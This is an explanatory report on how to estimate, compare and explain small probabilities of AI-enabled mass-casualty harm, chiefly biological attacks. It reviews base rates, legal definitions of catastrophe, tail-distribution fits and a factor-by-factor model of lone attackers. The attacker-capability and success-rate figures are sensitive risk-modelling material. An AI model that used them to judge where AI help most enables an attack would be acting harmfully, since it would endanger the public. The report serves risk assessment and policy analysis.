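# Estimating, comparing and explaining small probabilities of catastrophic AI-enabled harm

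## What a small probability of AI-enabled catastrophe has to specify

Estimates of AI-enabled catastrophic risk give the probability that artificial intelligence will help cause death or damage on a very large scale. The usual concern is misuse, where a general-purpose AI model might give someone the knowledge to develop a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon that they could not have developed alone. Researchers, expert panels and AI companies have tried to estimate how likely this is to cause mass death. The published estimates tend to be small: a few tenths of a percent a year for a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and somewhat over 1% if AI systems reach certain capabilities.

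Most of these figures concern biological weapons. A contagious disease can spread far beyond the people first exposed, so a very small group could in principle cause deaths far out of proportion to its resources. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its 2026 account of how it complies with AI safety laws, cites this higher potential severity as the reason for putting biological tests first. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, require classified knowledge, specialised equipment and fissile material. Anthropic (2026), another developer, listed biological weapons among four priority risks in its proposals to governments, but not chemical or nuclear weapons.

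### The basic terms

The annual probability of an event is the chance that it happens at least once in a given year. If that chance were 0.3% every year, the event would happen in about three of every thousand years.

Baseline risk is the risk without the AI capability under study, though other AI may still be in use. Uplift is how much using AI increases a person's success at a harmful task, and it also depends on what the AI is compared with. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, so a new model can show large uplift by that measure and still add little to what people could do with models from a year ago.

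Uplift is only one ingredient of risk. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm from one route of attack as

expected harm per year = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the average harm when one does. They work this out once with AI and once without, and count only the difference as harm that AI adds. Uplift acts mainly on P, but AI could also raise N, by drawing in people who would not otherwise have tried, or h. For biological weapons they found the evidence too thin to derive a numerical threshold from the formula.

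Expected deaths are the average number of deaths per year, weighting each possible death toll by its probability. A 0.3% annual chance of an epidemic that kills exactly 100,000 people comes to 300 expected deaths a year. If the 0.3% is instead the chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, 300 is a minimum, since some such epidemics would kill far more.

The gap between the floor and the true figure depends on the difference between the median and the mean. Suppose nine such epidemics in ten would kill 100,000 people and the tenth would kill 10 million. The median toll, the middle value when the tolls are ranked, is 100,000. The mean is 1.09 million, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the one worst case. A quantity is heavy-tailed when rare extreme values make up much of its average, as they do here.

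Readers of a published summary can easily mistake a median for a mean. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives 2,000 expected deaths a year from epidemics started by lone attackers, before any new AI capability. The 90% credible interval, the range that the estimator believes has a 90% probability of containing the true value, runs from 146 to 35,000. The 2,000 is the median of the simulated results. If those results are roughly lognormal, as is common when several uncertain factors multiply together, their mean is about four times as high.

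Individual risk is one person's chance of dying, and societal risk is the chance of many deaths in one event. If 2,000 expected deaths a year are spread evenly over eight billion people, each person has a one-in-four-million chance of dying each year. A hazard that killed 2,000 people a year one at a time would produce the same individual risk but almost no societal risk.

### Five things to fix

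A probability such as 0.3% means little unless the estimator specifies the size of the harm, the time period, whose actions count, what AI can do, and which safeguards are in place.

The size of the harm usually makes the largest difference. In the Lugar survey of 2005, which Righetti cites, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear terrorist attack at 50% over five years, or about 13% a year. That is roughly forty times the 0.3% that experts more recently gave for a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The two groups need not disagree, because an epidemic that large is a much narrower event than an attack with any of four kinds of weapon.

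A probability of catastrophe needs a period with a length and a starting date. "Within five years" refers to different years in an estimate made in 2005 than in one made now, and an estimate with no period cannot be compared with other estimates.

An estimate also has to specify whose actions count, which is easier to overlook. "Human-caused" can cover laboratory accidents and state weapons programmes as well as terrorists. Righetti counts only individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic, and says that anthrax and misuse by states need separate analysis. Righetti's baseline for this narrower set is 0.15% a year, half the experts' 0.3%. The gap might come from the excluded actors, the different definition of the event, or a real difference of opinion, and the two percentages alone aren't enough to tell which.

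An assumption about AI capability is only useful if someone could check whether it has come true. "If AI becomes much better at biology" is too vague to check. Righetti's checkable condition is that a randomised trial shows AI raising the share of science graduates able to complete the laboratory stage by ten percentage points, and an expert panel finds that AI helps to produce satisfactory attack plans.

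Safeguards include what the developer does, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests and watching for misuse, what everyone else does, and how a company releases its model. Anterola and colleagues account for release by applying a multiplier to the harm from AI. The multiplier is 1 for a model that the public reaches through the company's own servers, below 1 for a model open only to vetted users, and possibly above 1 for a model whose files anyone can download, because users can then remove the protections. These values are the researchers' own assumptions, but anyone who leaves release conditions out of an estimate is in effect assuming a value too, without stating it.

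Changing a single item in the specification can change the estimate almost fourfold. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.5% if AI models gained several stated capabilities. The figure fell to 0.4% with safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. The experts, the event and the period were the same, and a headline could present either number as "the risk from AI". Because the 0.4% assumes both measures together, we can't tell from these two figures how much of the fall is due to each.

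### What counts as catastrophic in law and company policy

Legislators and companies have had to specify the first of these items, the size of the harm, and they have chosen different sizes.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models, which are models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user.

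The exclusions in SB 53 deal with some of the other items. The law excludes lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of general-purpose AI that includes frontier models. This second exclusion is a legal version of a baseline, and it is strict because a developer cannot argue that a rival's foundation model would have given the same answer. The definition specifies no probability or time period, so the words "foreseeable and material" have to convey how likely and how soon the harm must be.

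New York has changed its casualty threshold, and older commentary may still give the previous one. An earlier text of the state's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The definitions now in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) match California's, including the threshold of more than 50 people, and take effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adds that a loss in the value of equity is not property damage, so a fall in share prices does not count toward the $1 billion threshold. Illinois followed in 2026 with a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois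 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls virtually identical.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a procedure for assessing risk but no common death count. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers who follow the Code estimate the probability and severity of each "systemic risk" from their models, then compare the results with measurable risk tiers set in advance. It is the only regime compared here whose required assessment includes probability. However, two companies can comply with different tiers. OpenAI's tiers for biological and chemical risk, for instance, describe what a model can help a novice or an expert do and don't specify a number of deaths.

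OpenAI uses two thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own policy for the gravest risks, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For legal compliance, OpenAI uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses. Both thresholds are in use, since OpenAI (2026) said when it published its compliance document in May 2026 that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

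| Rule or policy | People | Money | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | Law, approved September 2025 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | Law, effective 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | No common figure | No common figure | Voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act |
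| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Company policy |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 dead | $1 billion in property damage or losses | Company policy written to meet the laws |

A California regulator could not use a forecast for an epidemic with 100,000 deaths as the probability of an incident covered by the state's law. Such an epidemic is two thousand times the size of the smallest incident the law covers, so the forecast leaves out every smaller attack. It also includes epidemics to which no AI model contributed, which are outside the law's scope.

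The size of a harm and its expected value are easy to confuse in these comparisons. OpenAI's definition of severe harm describes how bad an outcome is, but Righetti applies it to an average. He concludes that lone attackers with the assumed AI help would meet the definition because they would cause 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion. That figure averages many years in which nothing happens with a few in which millions die. An epidemic with 2.5 million deaths, Righetti's central figure, is severe harm under the definition however unlikely it may be. Whether it is likely enough to require action is a separate judgement, for which the definition gives no probability threshold.

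### Converting between periods

To turn an annual probability into one for a longer period, work with the chance that nothing happens. If the annual probability is p and stays the same, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − p, and through n years (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one event in n years is the remainder:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the annual probability p of an epidemic is 0.3%, the probability of at least one in five years is 1 − 0.997^5, or about 1.5%. Over a century it is about 26%. Multiplying 0.3% by 100 gives 0.3, which is the expected number of epidemics in a century. This is higher than the probability of at least one because it also counts any second or third epidemic. Over short periods the two methods give nearly the same result.

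| Annual probability | 5 years | 10 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (experts' baseline) | 1.5% | 3.0% | 26% |
| 0.4% (AI capabilities with safeguards) | 2.0% | 3.9% | 33% |
| 1.5% (AI capabilities without them) | 7.3% | 14% | 78% |

The figure 1.5% appears twice in the table, once as the baseline risk over five years and once as the annual risk with more capable AI. Over the same length of time, the second risk is about five times the first, but readers can't see this if the time period is left out.

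A probability P over n years corresponds to a constant annual probability of p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n), so the Lugar survey's 50% over five years is equivalent to 13% a year.

All of this assumes a constant rate, which is hard to defend for AI. Respondents in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* considered what would happen if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, which the median respondent expected after 2030. The researchers then ran the comparison and found that existing models already matched such a team. One of the conditions separating the baseline from the higher estimate of 1.5% had therefore been met years earlier than the median respondent expected. That estimate also depended on other capabilities, so the result doesn't show that the annual risk had risen to 1.5%.

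When the annual rate changes, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe over several years is found by multiplying each year's own chance of avoiding one. Two years at 0.3% followed by three at 1.5% give a 5.0% chance of catastrophe over the five years, against 1.5% if the rate had stayed at 0.3%. If safeguards bring the rate down to 0.4% after a single year at 1.5%, the total is 2.9%. The total depends heavily on when the rate rises and when safeguards lower it, and nobody knows those dates. That is a good reason to give separate figures for the next few years and to treat the 26% for a century as arithmetic rather than a forecast.

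## Estimating from past events

The 0.3% baseline in the previous section came from expert judgement. The other way to get such a number is to count how often the event has happened and divide by the number of years. The result is a base rate, and the set of past cases behind it is the reference class. This is difficult for human-caused epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths because there have been perhaps two since 1945, or perhaps none.

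### When the count is zero or close to it

When an event has not happened in n years, the rule of three puts the upper 95% bound on its annual probability at about 3/n. Dividing the number of events by the number of years would give an estimate of zero, which is not credible. The bound comes from setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of n years without an event, to 5% and solving for p. For the 80 years from 1946 to 2025, the bound is 3/80, or 3.75%. At any higher annual probability, the chance of at least one event in that period would have been above 95%.

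Most decisions need a best estimate as well as a ceiling. For k events in n years, Laplace's rule estimates the annual probability as (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is equivalent to adding two years to the record, one with an event and one without. The rule assumes that, before looking at the record, every annual probability between 0 and 100% is equally likely. The Jeffreys estimate, (k + 0.5)/(n + 1), adds one year and half an event. It starts with more weight on probabilities close to 0 or 100%, which suits rare events better.

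| Events in 80 years | Events divided by years | Jeffreys estimate | 90% credible interval (Jeffreys) | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6% | 0.002% to 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 1.3% | 1.9% | 0.2% to 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 3.1% | 0.7% to 6.8% | 3.7% |

With no events in 80 years, Laplace's rule gives twice the Jeffreys estimate, and the whole difference comes from the starting assumption. The credible interval for zero events also spans a factor of about a thousand. For both reasons, it would be a mistake to present 0.6% as established by the record.

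Eighty years without an event is weak evidence for distinguishing even between rates that would lead to quite different policies. The chance of such a record is 79% if the rate is 0.3% a year and 30% if it is 1.5% a year, so the record is less than three times as likely at the lower rate.

The estimate also depends on the starting date. The count could reasonably begin in 1976, a few years after the first genetic engineering experiments. Zero events in 50 years give a Jeffreys estimate of 1.0% instead of 0.6%, only because the record is shorter. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, had a similar problem when it counted four natural pandemics in the previous 100 years, which implies a 33.5% chance of at least one in the next ten. The group noted that the 1918 influenza fell just outside the window. Starting in 1918 would raise the figure to about 38%. Moving the start by a few years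 can change the estimate far more when only one or two events are on record.

### Whether the count is zero, one or two

Which row of the table applies depends on the influenza of 1977 and on COVID-19.

The 1977 virus was an H1N1 influenza, a type that had stopped circulating in people in 1957. It reappeared in northern China in May 1977 and spread around the world. Its genes almost matched those of strains from about 1950, which is odd because an influenza virus keeps mutating as it spreads. *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (Rozo and Gronvall, 2015) concluded that the epidemic was probably not natural, but that the evidence could not settle whether it came from a laboratory accident, a live vaccine trial or deliberate release as a weapon. *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences*, a later review, favours an accident or a vaccine trial. *A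 Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic* (Burke and Schleunes, 2024) traces a chain of events that begins with a swine influenza outbreak at a US Army base in 1976 and the national vaccine programme that followed. The World Health Organization, however, ruled out a laboratory origin in 1978, after Soviet and Chinese researchers told it that the laboratories concerned had not worked with the virus for a long time, if ever.

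All three of Rozo and Gronvall's origins are human-caused, so an estimator who accepts their conclusion doesn't have to choose among them. The death toll is harder to establish. The illness was mild and mainly affected people under about 26, and *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* notes that estimates of global deaths vary widely. Some researchers put the US death rate at about 5 per 100,000 people, slightly below an ordinary influenza season. At that rate, about 210,000 of the world's 4.2 billion people would have died. One review article gives 700,000. Both figures are above the threshold, but the lower one comes from applying the US rate to every country, and some of those people might have died of another influenza strain that winter anyway.

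COVID-19 killed more than 100,000 people within months, but its origin is disputed. Some scientists think the virus reached people from animals, probably through the wildlife trade in Wuhan, while others suspect an accident at a research laboratory in the city. Nobody has identified the infected animals that would confirm the first account, or shown that a laboratory held the virus before the outbreak, which would support the second. Samotsvety includes COVID-19 in its list of natural pandemics, so it in effect accepts the first account.

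An estimator who would rather not decide whether each event qualifies can use a fractional count. Suppose, for illustration, that the 1977 epidemic has a 60% chance of qualifying and COVID-19 a 30% chance. The expected count is then 0.9, and the Jeffreys estimate is 1.4/81, or 1.7% a year. Averaging the three rows of the table, weighted by their probabilities, gives the same answer.

Neither case is a suspected terrorist attack, so an estimate about terrorism excludes both. The count is then zero, and the Jeffreys estimate is 0.6%. That is still four times Righetti's 0.15% baseline for lone attackers, which uses historical rates for separate steps of an attack rather than counting epidemics.

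### Choosing the reference class

The record of chemical and biological terrorism is short. In 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve agent. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Steph Batalis, a researcher at CSET, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history.

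Even these cases may not belong in the reference class for an epidemic. Sarin is a chemical, and anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so neither attack could have started one. They are better evidence of how often people try to kill with unconventional weapons. The class is more relevant without them, but then it has almost nothing in it. A class that includes them, along with bombings and shootings, has plenty of data, but about a different kind of event.

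The choice of which past events to count can change the estimate a lot. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) estimated the chance of at least one attack as deadly as that of September 11, 2001 occurring anywhere in the world between 1968 and 2007. When they split the attacks by weapon, the chance was 37% for explosives and 2.3% for chemical and biological weapons (90% interval 0 to 8.5%). The chance was lower for chemical and biological weapons, despite their greater potential to kill many people at once, because attacks with them are so rare at every size.

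The estimate also depends on the choice of incident database. Clauset and Woodard's main source, the RAND-MIPT database, lists 13,274 deadly attacks over those 40 years. The Global Terrorism Database lists 38,255 for nearly the same period, partly because its compilers define terrorism more broadly. For example, it includes the massacre of 1,180 Tutsi refugees in Rwanda in April 1994, which the RAND-MIPT database does not. Switching to the larger database raised one version of the estimate from 35% to 53%.

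Experienced forecasters also disagree about such choices. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, an analysis of a forecasting tournament on existential risks, found that forecasters disputed the base rate for most of the questions, including which period to use. For natural disease, most forecasters lowered the historical rate, usually because medicine has improved. No formula can settle which reference class is right, so the honest course is to calculate and publish the rates for two or three defensible classes, with the reason for preferring one.

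### Extrapolating from smaller events

Counting only catastrophes ignores any information that smaller events could provide. No terrorist attack has killed 100,000 people, but hundreds have killed ten or more. If event sizes follow a regular pattern, an analyst can fit a curve to the smaller, more common events and extend it to estimate the probability of larger, rarer ones.

The usual candidate is a power law. The share of events that are at least as large as x is

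share = (x/m)^(−a)

where m is the smallest size to which the curve applies, and a determines how quickly large events become rare. If a is 1.4, attacks ten times as deadly are about 25 times as rare. A smaller a means a heavier tail. If a is 1 or less, the average size is infinite, because the largest events grow faster than they thin out.

Clauset and Woodard include a simple version of the calculation. In their main database, 994 attacks killed at least ten people, and the exponent a is about 1.4. They count 2,749 deaths in New York on September 11, which is 275 times the minimum of ten. Since 275^(−1.4) is about 0.00038, the expected number of attacks that large among the 994 is about 0.38. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or about 32%.

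Their full method allows for more uncertainty. They removed the September 11 attack from the data, so that the largest remaining attack had about 500 deaths, then resampled the rest 10,000 times and refitted the curve each time. They also tried two curves with thinner tails. The log-normal, in which the logarithm of the number of deaths follows a bell curve, gave an 11% chance of an attack as large as September 11, and the other gave 19%. The power law gave 30% or 35%, depending on how they set the minimum size. They could not tell from the data which curve was right, so they reported a range of 11–35% and concluded that an attack as large as September 11 was not a statistical fluke. For 2012 to 2021, they forecast a 19–46% chance of another if the world continued to have about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, and 4–12% if the number fell to 400.

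The main criticism is of the assumption that attacks are independent and that their sizes all come from one unchanging distribution. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that other statisticians questioned this assumption and the modelling of extremes when the paper was discussed. Clauset and Woodard themselves expected the assumption to fail over long periods. The number of deadly attacks a year rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In their favour, the share of attacks that killed at least ten people stayed at about 8%.

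The same curve gives an unreliable estimate for 100,000 deaths, because that is 36 times the toll of the largest attack on record and most of the underlying attacks involved weapons whose effects do not spread from one victim to the next. The simple formula gives 0.25% over 40 years, or about 0.006% a year, which is a fiftieth of the experts' 0.3%.

Disease does spread, so past epidemics are a better guide to how large an engineered outbreak could become, though not to how often someone would start one. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compiled 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, with known death tolls for 182. They measured each epidemic's intensity (deaths per year as a share of world population) and found a power-law tail with an exponent of about 0.71, so epidemics ten times as intense are only about one-fifth as frequent.

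The number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over the period, so Marani and colleagues combined a fixed curve for intensity with a changing rate of outbreaks. They estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza had a 1.1% annual probability at the time. At the outbreak rate of 2000 to 2019, the probability is 0.25%, or once in 400 years, with a 95% interval of 332 to 489 years.

That interval understates the uncertainty, because it comes from randomly altering the historical records by up to 50% and does not allow for the possibility that the curve itself is wrong. Marani and colleagues also fitted the curve only to epidemics before 1946, because they wanted to study disease unchecked by vaccines or effective treatment. The 400-year estimate therefore combines a recent rate of outbreaks with the severity of epidemics before most modern medicine. In a conference abstract on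 the same work, they estimate that a pandemic killing most of humanity, which would be far larger than any in their four centuries of data, would recur in less than 12,000 years.

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, used a longer but sparser record of 72 epidemics since 429 BC, each with at least 1,000 deaths. The median toll is 76,000 and the mean 4.9 million. Above about 200,000 deaths, they found a tail so heavy (exponent α of about 0.6) that the average appears to be infinite, which is impossible because an epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive. They therefore stretched the scale so that the world's population lay at infinity, fitted the tail, and converted the result back. This raised the mean to 7 million deaths per epidemic. They did not estimate how often epidemics occur, so calculating expected deaths over a given period requires a separate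 estimate of that rate.

Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, objected to both the data and the curve. Most of the 72 cases came from a Wikipedia list that has only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but about one every two years after 2000, which surely reflects missing records. The list also omits the 1977 influenza. Cirillo and Taleb had tested their result by altering the death tolls by up to 20% and deleting up to seven epidemics at random. Corral replied that if some epidemics were more likely than others to go unrecorded, deleting known cases cannot correct for that bias. He then showed that a log-normal curve, which has a finite mean, fits the data about as well. The 21 largest epidemics were the only ones for which it brought no significant improvement over the power law.

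The choice of curve matters much more at some epidemic sizes than at others. With Corral's fitted values, 41% of the epidemics in such a list would kill at least 100,000 people under the power law and 46% under the log-normal. For epidemics with at least a billion deaths, the shares are about 1.7% and 0.25%, a sevenfold difference, and there are no data on epidemics that large. An estimate of expected deaths depends heavily on how likely these largest epidemics are.

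Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues instead used computer simulations of outbreaks, and estimated that respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. A simulation can include modern conditions that are missing from a list of old epidemics, but its results depend on the modeller's assumptions about severe outbreaks that nobody has observed.

### Whether the past still applies

The main objection to all these methods is that AI has changed the conditions that produced the record. For nearly all of the 80 years, nobody could ask a capable AI model for help with virology, so the lack of attacks in those years gives little reassurance about the next ten.

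Restricting the count to the years with capable AI doesn't help. There were no human-caused epidemics of this size from 2023 to 2025, and three years without one give a Jeffreys estimate of 12.5% a year, with an exact upper 95% bound of 63%. These figures show only that three years is too short a record. Waiting for more data is also slow. The chance of five years without such an epidemic is 98.5% if the annual risk is 0.3% and 93% if it has risen to 1.5%, so five such years would barely help distinguish the two.

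Defenders of base rates reply that any estimate of AI's effect needs a baseline, and that past events still provide it. They are correct when AI multiplies an existing risk. If AI makes an epidemic five times as likely, a baseline of 0.3% becomes 1.5%, an increase of 1.2 percentage points. A baseline of 0.6% becomes 3%, an increase of 2.4 points. Doubling the baseline therefore doubles the increase in risk attributed to AI, even if everyone agrees on the multiplier.

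But "fixes" is too strong, because the record is compatible with annual rates from 0.002% to almost 7%, depending on how one counts. The reply is also weaker if AI enables attacks by people who could never have succeeded before. These attacks would add to the baseline rather than multiply it, so the old rate would be a poor guide to their number.

A count of past attacks also can't separate the number of attempts from the chance that each succeeds. Biological attacks may be rare because few people want to commit them, or because those who do lack the ability. AI could raise the risk a great deal if ability is the obstacle, but much less if few people want to attack. Batalis told Transformer that with so few cases it is hard to say whether knowledge is the real barrier. US universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, and attacks remain extremely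 rare, which suggests that trained people usually lack the intent. This is much weaker evidence about people without training, whose lack of skill may have prevented attacks.

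## Building the estimate from the steps of an attack

An analyst who has no past catastrophes to count can split an attack into steps, estimate each one and multiply the results. No lone attacker is known to have started an epidemic, but there are records of how many people study biology, how often terrorist plots fail and how many people past epidemics killed. Splitting the attack also separates the number of attempts from the chance that each succeeds, which a count of past attacks can't do. The analyst can then adjust only the steps that AI changes.

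For a plan with three steps, the rule is

P(all succeed) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2)

If the three steps have success probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%, the plan has a 1% chance of success. Each probability after the first applies only to people who have completed the earlier steps, and they may be quite different from the average person who starts the plan.

### Righetti's six factors

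Righetti applies this method to people who act alone or in groups of up to five, without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. His formula is

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money. L is the share of them who could complete the laboratory stage, and O is the share of that group who could also overcome the practical and security obstacles outside the laboratory. R is the share who would try in a given year, where trying means putting in at least a month of effort. E is the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and D is the average number of deaths if it does.

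Righetti estimates the first four factors separately for three groups: people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates"), and everyone else. For the values with AI help, Righetti assumes the ten-point trial result and the satisfactory attack plans described earlier, and no new safeguards.

| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
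|---|---|---|---|
| A: people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: laboratory success | 20%; with AI 40% | 1%; with AI 11% | 0.1%; with AI 1% |
| O: operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| R: would try, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03; with AI 0.06 | 0.01; with AI 0.02 |
| E: becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| D: average deaths | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Righetti counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. That is a tenth of the threshold in the expert survey that produced the 0.3% baseline. His baseline is 0.15%, half the survey's, even though a lower threshold should make it higher. Righetti suggests that the survey's figure is higher partly because it includes laboratory accidents.

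### Where the inputs come from

The number of people is the best-documented factor. About 2,600 Americans a year earn a PhD in a relevant branch of biology. Righetti multiplies this by 16 to include earlier graduating classes, by 0.6 for the share with enough spare money, and by 3.5 for the rest of the world. He uses 16 classes rather than all 45 of working age because older classes were smaller and some of their skills are out of date. The product is about 90,000, which he raises to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates.

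Experts disagree far more about laboratory success. The only published figures Righetti found were 55–75% for highly skilled individuals and 0–5% for novices. He also used the expert survey behind the 0.3% baseline, whose respondents included 22 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments). After he allowed for people giving up, the answers implied about 11% for PhDs and 1% for science graduates.

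To estimate how quickly people give up, Righetti looked at how long terrorists had spent preparing past attacks and compared the results with data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. He settled on a rule that about half of those still trying drop out each time the length of the effort doubles. Under this rule, few would-be attackers would last a year, so AI would have to help people succeed within a few months to make a large difference.

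Righetti compared success rates for several kinds of difficult crime to estimate the chance of operational success. Of 32 plots to assassinate a US president since the Second World War, two injured the target, a success rate of 6%. Of 23 elaborate, high-value heists, 18 succeeded (78%). In a database of attempts to obtain unconventional weapons, 10 of the 48 attempts by individuals seeking biological agents succeeded (21%). None of these is a close match, and choosing among them requires judgement.

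The weakest input is the rate at which people would attempt an attack. Cases of people who pursued biological agents suggest about 0.01 per million science graduates a year, while the rate of presidential assassination attempts suggests about 0.1 per million. Survey answers for PhDs ranged from 1 to 100 per million. Righetti thought some respondents had misunderstood the question, so he treated the answers as an upper bound and chose 0.3. A rate of 1 per million, the bottom of the survey's range, would put the annual probability of an epidemic caused by PhDs alone at 0.4%, more than double his total for all three groups.

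The 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic is the product of three probabilities, 40%, 50% and 80%, rounded up from 16%. Righetti relied heavily on private conversations with experts and withheld the details as too sensitive to publish, so readers can't check this factor as they can the others. He estimated the number of deaths from the record of natural epidemics, with a 90% credible interval of 100,000 to 10 million.

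### Checking the arithmetic

Multiplying A, L, O and R gives the expected number of attacks a year from each group. This number is so small that it is almost the same as the probability of at least one attack in a year.

| | Baseline | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a year by biology PhDs | 0.0060 | 0.0121 |
| Attacks a year by science graduates | 0.0020 | 0.0436 |
| Attacks a year by everyone else | 0.0007 | 0.0132 |
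| All attacks a year | 0.0087 | 0.0688 |
| Annual probability of an epidemic (attacks × 20%) | 0.17% | 1.4% |

Righetti estimates 0.15% at baseline and 1.05% with AI help. These are medians from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats the process 100,000 times. The spread of results gives credible intervals of 0.02% to 1.4% at baseline and 0.15% to about 13% with AI help.

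The 67% and 33% for operational success in Righetti's summary table must be the shares of people who get through, although the table labels them as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". Read literally, that label would mean that only 33% of PhDs get through, but a more detailed table lists the same factor as a success rate, with 65% for PhDs and 26% for the other groups. The baseline comes to 0.17% on either reading, but with AI help the literal reading gives 2.4%, more than twice what Righetti reports.

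The success rate for people without a PhD also varies within the report. It is 33% in the summary, 26% in the detailed tables and 50% in the discussion. These rates give annual probabilities with AI help of 1.4%, 1.1% and 2.0%. The 26% rate gives the probability closest to the simulated result and is probably the value he used. The differences between these probabilities are small compared with the credible interval, but larger than a reader would expect from a figure printed as 1.05%.

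In Righetti's simulation, biology PhDs account for about 70% of the risk at baseline, although they are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model. With AI help, their share falls to 18%, and science graduates account for 63%. The number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try.

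Only about a third of the increase comes from the effect the trial would measure. If science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% and nothing else changes, the annual probability goes from 0.17% to 0.57%. The rest of the rise to 1.4% comes from Righetti's assumptions that AI would also help the other two groups in the laboratory, and that people without PhDs would be twice as likely to try once success became easier. Quoting 1% as the consequence of a ten-point trial result relies on both assumptions, which are plausible but would not be tested by a trial with science graduates.

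### Median and mean

Righetti estimates that AI help raises expected deaths from a baseline of 2,000 a year to 14,000 (90% credible interval 1,200 to 305,000). Multiplying his central values does not reproduce these numbers. An annual probability of 0.15% times an average of 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 deaths a year, almost double his baseline.

The mismatch arises because the 2,000 is a median, as the labels on his charts show, while the 2.5 million is close to a mean. His range for deaths is 100,000 to 10 million. A log-normal curve with 90% of its weight in that range has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million.

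Each run of the simulation gives the deaths to expect in an average year if one particular set of inputs is correct. The overall expected deaths are the mean across all the runs. Righetti doesn't print that mean. The earlier estimate of about four times the median comes from fitting a log-normal curve to his baseline range of 146 to 35,000:

median = √(146 × 35,000) ≈ 2,300

σ = ln(35,000 / 146) / 3.29 ≈ 1.67

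mean = median × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 9,000

Here σ measures the spread of the curve, and 3.29 is the number of standard deviations between the 5th and 95th percentiles of a bell curve. The fitted median is close to the printed 2,000, so the curve fits reasonably well. The mean of 9,000 is not Righetti's own figure.

The same calculation with AI help gives a mean of about 79,000 deaths a year. The fit is poorer, with a median of 19,000 instead of the published 14,000. Keeping the published median and taking only the spread from the published range gives a mean of about 58,000. With either method, AI adds 50,000 to 70,000 expected deaths a year, several times the 12,000 that Righetti reports.

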